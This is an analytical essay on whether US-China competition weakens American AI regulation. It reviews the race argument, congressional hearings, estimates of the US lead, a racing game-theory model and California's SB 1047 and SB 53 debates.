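# National-security competition as a cause of weak domestic AI regulation

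## The argument that rivalry with China requires light AI rules

The United States and China compete for military, technological and political power, and since about 2017 American politicians and executives have increasingly described artificial intelligence as the decisive field of that rivalry. This view gave rise to the race argument, which is that a country must keep its AI rules light because strict rules would let a rival state overtake it. In the United States, the argument is usually directed against developer duties, which are legal obligations on AI companies to protect the public, such as testing a model before release, disclosing how it behaves, reporting incidents and paying for harm. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

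Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The legal scholar Abiri (2025) quotes the line in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as typical of Washington and calls the policy behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice".

### The argument at its strongest

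The argument is stronger than its slogans suggest. Advanced AI helps with cyberattack and cyberdefence, intelligence work and weapons, so a country that leads in it gains power over others. The American lead is also small. At the 2025 hearing, Cruz asked how close China had come, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the gap at "not a huge amount of time" (Fortune, 2025). American rules take up developers' time and money but do not slow laboratories in Hangzhou or Beijing. Developers can also leave. Rob Strayer, policy chief of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that open-source models and cheaper computing would let developers move almost anywhere to escape "stifling regulations".

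This argument goes beyond an ordinary complaint about red tape because the rival is China. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that governments can use AI to track, influence or coerce particular people through their voice data, biometric scans, purchases and medical records. The open question for Feith was whether governments with courts and elections would wield that power, or authoritarian ones, "especially Beijing's". On this view, losing the lead in AI is worse than losing a market, because the winner also sets the terms on which everyone else lives with AI.

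A person who fears AI can therefore accept the race argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned Congress in July 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years. In the same testimony, he argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri summarizes the race argument as "win first, tidy up later". The argument holds only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers, and speed is worth more than the added risk, and Abiri disputes all three.

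People make this argument for different reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming academic paper, lists investors such as Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. It also names defence contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI, along with OpenAI, a Meta-funded advocacy group and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar. Some sell to the Pentagon and some want fewer rules, but the article acknowledges that others sincerely believe the argument and have legitimate concerns.

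### From Beijing's plan to the 2023 hearings

Transformer dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Defence circles in the United States noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race.

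By the following spring, the rivalry had come up in a debate about regulation that had little to do with AI. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had bought Facebook users' data from an app developer. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which legal changes would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Senate record of the hearing, Zuckerberg favoured simple explanations of how companies use data, and full control for users over what they share. He also said that companies should obtain special consent for face recognition, but that Americans still had to be free to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer presents this as a warning against restrictions, but it is milder in the record, where Zuckerberg accepted a restriction in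 the same answer.

Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, photographed by the Associated Press, were blunter than his testimony. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quoted the entry on antitrust: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He also told Senator Dan Sullivan that Chinese internet firms were a "strategic and competitive threat" that American technology policy should take into account, a remark that Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* presented alongside the notes. In one day's testimony and preparation, he used competition with China as a reason both for leeway on face recognition and for not breaking up Facebook, two policies with almost nothing in common. An argument used to support such different policies deserves some suspicion, whatever its merits in a particular case.

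In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, took rivalry with China as a reason for the state to do more. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice chair, Robert Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and that the United States had to win. They called for $40 billion for federal AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, a new academy to train technologists for government, and a White House council on technology. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* called for a "stronger government-led technology strategy" and, in the same chapter, a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. The commissioners did worry about stifling private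 innovation, but their recommendations are evidence against the view that competition with China leads straight to light rules.

The race argument took its present form in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and its first big target was the idea of a pause in AI development. At an April hearing of a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, which Gizmodo covered, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND doubted that anyone could verify an international pause. Shyam Sankar of Palantir said that an American pause could let China set the world's standards. Schmidt argued that a pause would only help China, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that he had "skin in the game" as an investor in military AI. The argument is strong against a pause, because a pause stops the work. Requiring developers to test a model or report an accident is a far smaller burden, so applying the argument to such rules would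 require further evidence about their cost.

That year's hearings on ordinary regulation were different. In May, Altman and IBM's privacy chief asked senators for heavier regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023). Senators of both parties broadly agreed that AI needed rules, CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Senator Chris Coons did raise China, fearing that Chinese models would spread a pro-China "point of view", but his concern was the models' output, and he proposed building AI that promoted open markets.

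Six years of talk about an AI race had not stopped people from publicly supporting rules. When trade groups testified to the subcommittee in September, Strayer warned in a written statement that "overly broad and prescriptive regulation" could cede American leadership to competitors, "including authoritarian nations". But Strayer also said that public trust would speed the adoption of AI, and asked Congress to check where existing law fell short before writing more. Victoria Espinel, who led BSA, a trade group for software companies, went further and called it "essential" to require impact assessments and risk mitigation. Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* described fear of China as compounding an older worry about innovation. The article also relayed Senator Chuck Schumer's report that everyone at a closed meeting, mostly technology executives,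 had raised a hand for a government role in regulating AI.

### Justification, belief and effect

Three claims often appear together in this debate: that rivalry with China justifies light AI rules, that decision-makers believe it does, and that the rules would be stronger if the rivalry were absent or milder.

The argument that rivalry with China requires light AI rules can be sound, sincerely believed, or a cause of weak regulation, and any of these can be true without the others. A senator may sincerely accept a bad argument and block a bill because of it, in which case the rivalry weakens the rules without justifying weak rules. If the bill never had the votes to pass, the senator may be just as sincere, but the rivalry changes nothing. Another legislator may think the argument is nonsense but still vote no for fear of advertisements that say "soft on China", so the rivalry still weakens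 the rules.

Abiri's article mainly criticizes the justification for light AI rules, but it also claims that the fear of falling behind has produced a "reluctance to impose strict domestic constraints". It supports this claim with many speeches, hearing statements and company submissions. These clearly show that people often make the argument, but not that the argument caused a bill to fail.

When a weak AI rule coincides with loud talk of China, the rivalry may have influenced the decision. The clearest example of the rivalry shaping policy is the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which would not exist without it.

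Alternatively, a third factor may cause both the talk of rivalry and the weak rule. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which in 2025 ran advertisements about an AI race with China while its chief executive argued against a "patchwork" of state laws. If a state bill fails because companies lobbied hard against it, their commercial interest may explain both the advertisements and the failure, even if concern about China changed no votes.

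The argument can also be a pretext, a stated reason that did not drive the decision. Transformer retells a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one person's judgement, and it concerns funding rather than rules, but it shows that someone close to the matter suspected a pretext.

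Rivalry with China can be both a pretext for light AI rules and a cause of them, because a speaker who doesn't believe the argument may still persuade others with it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. If Sacks is right, even cynical appeals to the rivalry have real effects, since they work only on an audience that is already afraid. Abiri's article seems to take a similar view, placing real security concerns at the heart of the framing while also saying that the policy persists because it serves powerful interests.

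A scenario axis is a major uncertainty, drawn as a line between two extremes, that scenario writers use to generate different futures. If rivalry with China causes weak AI rules, a single axis may serve for both. But if something else causes both, or rivalry is a pretext for weak rules, a single axis leaves out futures in which fierce rivalry goes with strict rules or calm relations go with lax ones.

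### Duties on developers and controls against adversaries

Much of the confusion about whether rivalry weakens "AI regulation" arises because the phrase covers both developer duties and security controls. Security controls are measures a state uses to guard AI against its adversaries. They include export limits on chips, protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and government testing of models for military or cyber risks. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same company and even involve the same test. For example, a government that tests whether a model would help hackers is applying a security control, but requiring the developer to run such tests and publish the results to protect the public is a developer duty.

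Rivalry with China may well push domestic AI rules and export controls in opposite directions, because the fear that makes a testing law look like a handicap also makes an export ban look prudent. After Washington and Beijing both published AI plans in the summer of 2025, a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee met to discuss the contest with China, and MeriTalk reported that senators of both parties were considering tighter export controls.

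This gives a rough check on sincerity. Someone moved only by fear of China should oppose rules that slow American firms and support rules that slow Chinese ones. Amodei fits this pattern, since he has argued against a pause and for tighter limits on chips, although those limits also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. ITI fits less well. ITI's Strayer invoked authoritarian rivals to argue against broad regulation in 2023, yet Transformer reports that the council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also pushed back against stronger export controls. Commercial interest would predict both positions. The chipmaker Nvidia has countered that America wins by spreading its technology, so export controls are themselves a handicap in the race. That may be correct, but it means that the race argument can be used against almost any rule, and that an observer can infer little about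 someone's motive from an appeal to China alone.

### Four questions for each case

Whether rivalry weakened a particular rule is a question about that rule, and the evidence will differ from one case to the next. The same four questions apply each time:

1. What reasons did the decision-makers themselves give?
2. Does the timing fit, so that the rule weakened after the rivalry sharpened and not before?
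3. What would probably have happened without the rivalry?
4. What else could explain the result?

Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to fake, so they are stronger evidence when giving them hurts the speaker. The third question is what would have happened to the rule if the rivalry had been absent or milder. It is the hardest of the four to answer, and the usual guide is how similar rules fared when China mattered less. Congress has a weak record of regulating technology. Just Security noted in 2023 that comprehensive privacy bills from 2019 and 2022 had both lapsed without reintroduction, and Senator Josh Hawley called the failure to deal with social media "nearly an unmitigated disaster". Congress might therefore have left AI unregulated even without a race with China.

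Altman's change of tone on regulation between 2023 and 2025 has several possible causes, and his statements alone don't show how much each contributed. In May 2023 he told senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks". Two years later, at Cruz's hearing, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He said of proposals for the federal standards agency NIST to set AI standards, "I don't think we need it", though they might help, according to Tech Policy Press. The stated reason in 2025 was the need to stay ahead of China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its strong R1 model that January. But Altman had been warning officials about China since 2017, so the rivalry could explain the change only if it had intensified. The change of president fits the timing equally well, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump took office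 and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. California had also come close to enacting safety-testing duties by then, and it is easier to support regulation in general than a specific bill that imposes costs.

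## Whether lighter rules protect a national lead

Light rules could be a poor way to stay ahead of China even if every politician who invokes China is sincere. Abiri judges the policy by its own aim, national security, and disputes three premises behind it: that a burst of unregulated development would create a lead rivals cannot quickly close, that duties such as testing, licensing and disclosure slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first protects a country more than hasty deployment endangers it. The case for light rules fails if any one of these premises is false. The evidence on them is more mixed than Abiri allows.

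### How far ahead the United States is

Abiri's main evidence that leads do not last comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, nearly twelve times its private AI investment. Abiri attributes this to more efficient computing, laboratories publishing models and research, and researchers taking their knowledge to new employers or countries.

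A more recent series from Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research service, put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that Bloomberg's figure had fallen to about 3% by October. Bloomberg's series conflicts with Stanford's, which put the gap below 2% more than a year before Bloomberg put it at 9%.

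Estimates of the gap in months have changed much less. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months. But Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had shrunk to two or three months, and in July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had eliminated much of the American lead.

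The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On an unpublished test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. When models get nearly everything right, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much more capable. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its model looked only two months behind. Similarly, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, but in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

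Months are therefore the better guide, and most of these estimates put the American lead in 2026 at six to nine months. Any particular advance spreads quickly. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by only four months. But American companies have kept producing the next advance. Abiri's evidence is strong against the plan to win first and regulate afterwards, because a lead that has to be renewed every few months is never finally won. It is weaker against the claim that a continuing lead is worth protecting.

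A narrow gap also supports the case for lighter rules. If the United States is only seven months ahead, a rule that delays American developers by seven months could erase the lead. One reply is that a Chinese lead would be just as brief, unless leads start to compound. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that early leaders in AI would gain advantages that build on themselves. That may prove right if AI systems come to do most AI research. But a compounding lead should grow, and the American lead has stayed about the same size for three years.

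The effect of an American delay also depends on how China keeps up. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in its *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Chinese developers depend on American chips and on distillation, which means putting hundreds of thousands or millions of queries to a rival's model and training a new model on the answers. To the extent that McGuire is right, an American delay would delay China too, because Chinese developers would have to wait for new American models to distill. McGuire proposes cutting Chinese companies off from American computing power, a security control that does not require lighter duties on developers at home. Abiri doubts that chip limits work well, and points out that DeepSeek reached the level of OpenAI's o1 model with export-restricted chips.

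### What rules cost developers

Supporters of light rules have made strong claims about the harm that stricter rules do. Google told the White House in 2025 that "for too long, AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm to innovation and competitiveness. OpenAI warned that developers would move to places with fewer rules. David Sacks wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks's complaint is the most relevant here, because rules that slow both countries equally do not change which one leads. It is partly out of date, since China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

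Regulation can be expensive. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and some stopped offering certain mortgages. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for technology companies, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, although the survey also pointed to a shortage of capital and skilled staff.

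Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives the best-known reply in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). As Abiri summarizes the argument, Bradford attributes Europe's lack of technology giants mainly to shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, rather than to strict technology regulation. Bradford accepts that compliance costs are real, especially for small companies, but argues that some rules encourage innovation. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, is meant to make it easier for new companies to challenge the dominant ones.

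Bradford's explanation is a good answer to the claim that regulation ruins an industry, but a less complete answer to the race argument, because it concerns a gap between two economies that opened over decades. A country could have a thriving AI industry under strict rules and still lose four months on one important model.

Abiri adds examples from other industries. Financial start-ups that joined a British regulator's "sandbox", a scheme for trying out products under supervision, raised 15% more funding. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to promote innovation. To show that a well-funded regulator can work fast, Abiri notes that the median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set the Food and Drug Administration deadlines and let it charge companies fees. But ten months is longer than the American lead in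 AI, so an AI review that long would be a serious handicap if China had nothing similar.

None of these figures measures what a safety law costs a frontier developer. The closest evidence on delay comes from China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months during a security assessment. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. The Chinese rules cover political content as well as safety, so they are an imperfect guide to an American law, but these approval times suggest that the delay from one requirement can vary roughly tenfold.

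For the largest companies, delay probably matters more than money. Suppose a law cost each of ten frontier developers $10 million a year. The total of $100 million would be about a tenth of one percent of the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. The same cost would burden a start-up far more. The delay depends on what the law requires. A company can write a safety plan or report an incident while it trains its next model, but a licensing rule would keep a finished model off the market until the licence was granted.

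### Whether speed buys security

The general case for being first is old in international relations. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. Hacking provides a more concrete case. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire warned about open-weight models that can break into companies' systems by themselves, since users can easily strip out the safeguards. A country whose laboratories have such abilities six months early can use the time to find and repair weaknesses in its own software, so even a short lead has some value. The tests found Chinese models furthest behind in hacking.

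Abiri replies that light rules leave a country exposed to its own technology. Language models may soon give people without expert training much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and a government that drops requirements to test models or to screen orders for synthetic DNA makes misuse easier for everyone. Later, companies under pressure to be first may release systems they cannot control. But the real conflict is over rules that delay the most capable models, so some of Abiri's examples are beside the point. Labels on synthetic media and audits of social networks would hardly slow a frontier developer, and a firm believer in the race could support both.

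In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country racing to build artificial general intelligence raises its own risk of catastrophe, that the benefits of racing may be smaller than supporters think, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race as well. They are answering supporters who treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

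### A condition for light rules

The three premises can be combined in one inequality. Light rules pay only if

V × d × s > Δp × H

V is the value to national security of one month's lead, d is the number of months a rule delays developers, and s is the share of that delay that becomes a lasting loss of lead. On the right, Δp is how much the rule cuts the probability of a serious accident, and H is the harm such an accident would do. The table applies the condition to two imaginary laws, with invented numbers.

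| | Testing and reporting law | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of a month's lead | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| d, delay | half a month | 6 months |
| s, share of the delay lost for good | 20% | 50% |
| **V × d × s** | **$1 billion** | **$120 billion** |
| Δp, cut in accident probability | 0.2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| H, harm from an accident | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
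| **Δp × H** | **$4 billion** | **$20 billion** |
| Better policy | The law | Light rules |

The licence improves safety five times as much as the testing law but is still the worse policy, because it causes twelve times the delay and each lost month costs more. Changing one number can reverse this result. If China mostly copies American models, so that only 5% of the delay is permanent, the licence costs $12 billion and is worth having. It is also worth having if an accident would do more than $12 trillion of harm.

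V and H are the hardest numbers to agree on because neither has an obvious upper limit. Someone who thinks an AI accident could kill most of humanity will accept almost any rule that makes it less likely, while someone who thinks the leader in AI will dominate the world will reject almost any rule that causes delay. People who hold both beliefs, as some AI executives seem to, cannot judge a rule by the stakes alone and have to argue about d, s and Δp.

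A month's lead may also be becoming more valuable. Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities improved almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, so a month now covers more progress. But faster progress also means that developers release more untested capabilities each month, which makes testing more valuable.

The condition leaves out companies' spending on compliance and any benefit from greater public trust. More importantly, it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, when one side's caution may affect how much risk the other takes.

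### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that interaction. In it, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety S between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − S wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability S and causes a disaster with probability 1 − S.

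A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill counts for more compared with cutting corners.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same S, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth S × e more than losing, so the gain is εSe/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting gain equal to cost gives

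S = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and it improves as skill becomes more important.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level S equals its margin over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1. The leader therefore takes every precaution when its margin is large and hardly any when it is small. The next table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 2.

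| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous in every column. But they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Knowing every team's capability is sometimes more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when enmity and μ are both low.

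The model partly supports people who want to protect the American lead, since a leader with a comfortable margin has room to be careful. But this helps only if the leader uses the margin for safety, and a government that cuts safety duties to preserve the margin may defeat the purpose. In all three equilibria, the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions. The teams' corner-cutting therefore adds danger without changing who wins, and a rule that bound all of them would remove that danger.

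### When governments choose the rules

The race argument is about a rule that binds only one side. The paper does not cover that case, but its assumptions are enough to work out an example. In this example, two teams know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1. Without rules, each chooses S = 0.5 and wins half the time, and the probability of disaster is 50%. A government then forces one team to take full precautions, and the other team sees this and adjusts.

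The free team's best choice is now about S = 0.82, because a slower opponent gives it less reason to gamble. It wins two times in three, so the regulated team loses ground, as the race argument predicts. But the probability of disaster falls to about 12%, and the regulated team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, even though that team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. In this example, whether to regulate alone depends on how the rival responds. If the free team ignores the rule and keeps S at 0.5, the regulated team's payoff drops to 0.125 and the probability of disaster is still 44%.

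Real governments differ from the model's teams in several ways. One law can bind several companies at once, and it isn't obvious what counts as a competitor. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of Chinese ones, so n could be two or several dozen. Governments can also restrict chips, inspect laboratories and sign agreements. The model's race ends with a single winner, whereas China has stayed months behind the United States for years. The model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but a government might care less about an accident abroad than about one at home.

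The model also assumes that precautions slow developers down, so it cannot be evidence that they do. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) makes the same assumption in its model of a race over many rounds, where safe development costs more and takes longer. If a company can test an AI system without delaying it, both models overstate the incentive to skip precautions.

The finding about information may not carry over to governments either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down together but can see each other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Secrecy therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, even though it reduces the danger in a race without one. Two governments that want to limit the race have good reason to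 let each other see their progress.

People may not behave like the model's teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants and found that falling behind in an idealised race led them to develop AI less safely. If governments and companies react in the same way, a rule that causes the United States to lose its lead could make American developers less careful, but a longer American lead could do the same to Chinese developers.

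## California's SB 1047 and its successor SB 53

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have given developers of the largest AI models legal duties to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. Opponents invoked China both times. The two bills are useful to compare because the governor, the author and most of the companies stayed the same, while competition with China sharpened and the bill became weaker.

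### What SB 1047 required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. No known model had yet used that much computing power, according to Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

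SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

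Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

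Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the maximum would be $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. But the bill did not require developers to get a licence, so the delay would probably have been closer to that of a testing and reporting law than a licensing law.

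Some of these provisions were security controls as much as developer duties. Developers needed defences appropriate to the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. A legislator worried about Chinese espionage could have supported all of these provisions.

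### China, Congress and the threat to leave

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, made the race argument most directly. In *How a California bill could have national implications in US' tech race*, Khosla Ventures' introduction to his article for The Sacramento Bee, he described "a race that will determine which values dominate the 21st century". He argued that advanced AI in Chinese hands was a far larger risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". That comparison understated the case for SB 1047, which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and automated crime, none of which requires a sentient machine.

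Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that backed the stopsb1047.com campaign, used competition with China as one of many arguments against the bill. In its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. It then listed seven objections to argue in detail: the effect on start-ups, criminal penalties, civil liability, damage to California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and the treatment of open-source models. It mentioned China again under California's economy, as one of the places developers might move to.

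Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, mentioned China in only one sentence of OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), as a reason to have rules. He wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". Two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), warned more broadly in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security". When Fortune (2024) summarized the opposition in July, it listed China last, after vague wording, legal liability, the power of large companies and the harm to start-ups and open-source developers.

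Kwon's main argument was that frontier AI is a federal matter. He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with biological or nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. This is a serious argument about who should write the rules, but a federal law with the same duties as SB 1047 would slow American developers just as much. In the letter, OpenAI endorsed three federal bills, which Kwon described as backing the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing and training workers. None of those measures would impose duties like SB 1047's on OpenAI. Given Congress's record on technology, waiting for a federal law would probably mean no such duties for some time.

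The warning that companies will leave California is hard to reconcile with the argument about competition with China. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that developers could "avoid its burdens by moving out of state". If so, California would lose jobs and tax revenue when a laboratory moved to Texas, but the United States would lose little ground to China. On that reading of the bill, the firm had a good argument about California's economy but a poor one about American leadership. If the bill still applied to companies that moved, it might slow the whole American industry, but companies would have no reason to leave. The two arguments are consistent only if companies would leave the country or lose valuable time in moving, and Kwon wrote only of engineers and entrepreneurs leaving "the state".

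### The supporters' reply

Fortune (2024) reported in August that Wiener called the warning that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. A law professor, a computer scientist and two leading AI researchers made the same point in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that it would be "absurd" to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy rather than test their models, and that SB 1047 was less restrictive than comparable rules in Europe and China. If they were right about China, the bill would have narrowed a difference between American and Chinese rules, although the two are hard to compare directly.

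Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends 'highly reasonable' SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024) reported that two former defence officials had also endorsed the bill. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considered it a practical way to deal with near-term risks to national security, as The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* noted. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, welcomed its cybersecurity duties because an adversary might steal a powerful model. Two retired officials do not speak for the Pentagon, but their support makes it hard to treat national security as an argument only against the bill.

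Anthropic is a similar case. Amodei had argued against an American pause a year earlier, yet the company gave the final bill what Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, called "measured support". Legislators had by then adopted some of the changes Anthropic asked for. They narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, dropped criminal penalties for perjury, and asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. According to Lovely, Anthropic wanted to let developers write their own safety plans and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The changes made at Anthropic's request had therefore somewhat weakened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom.

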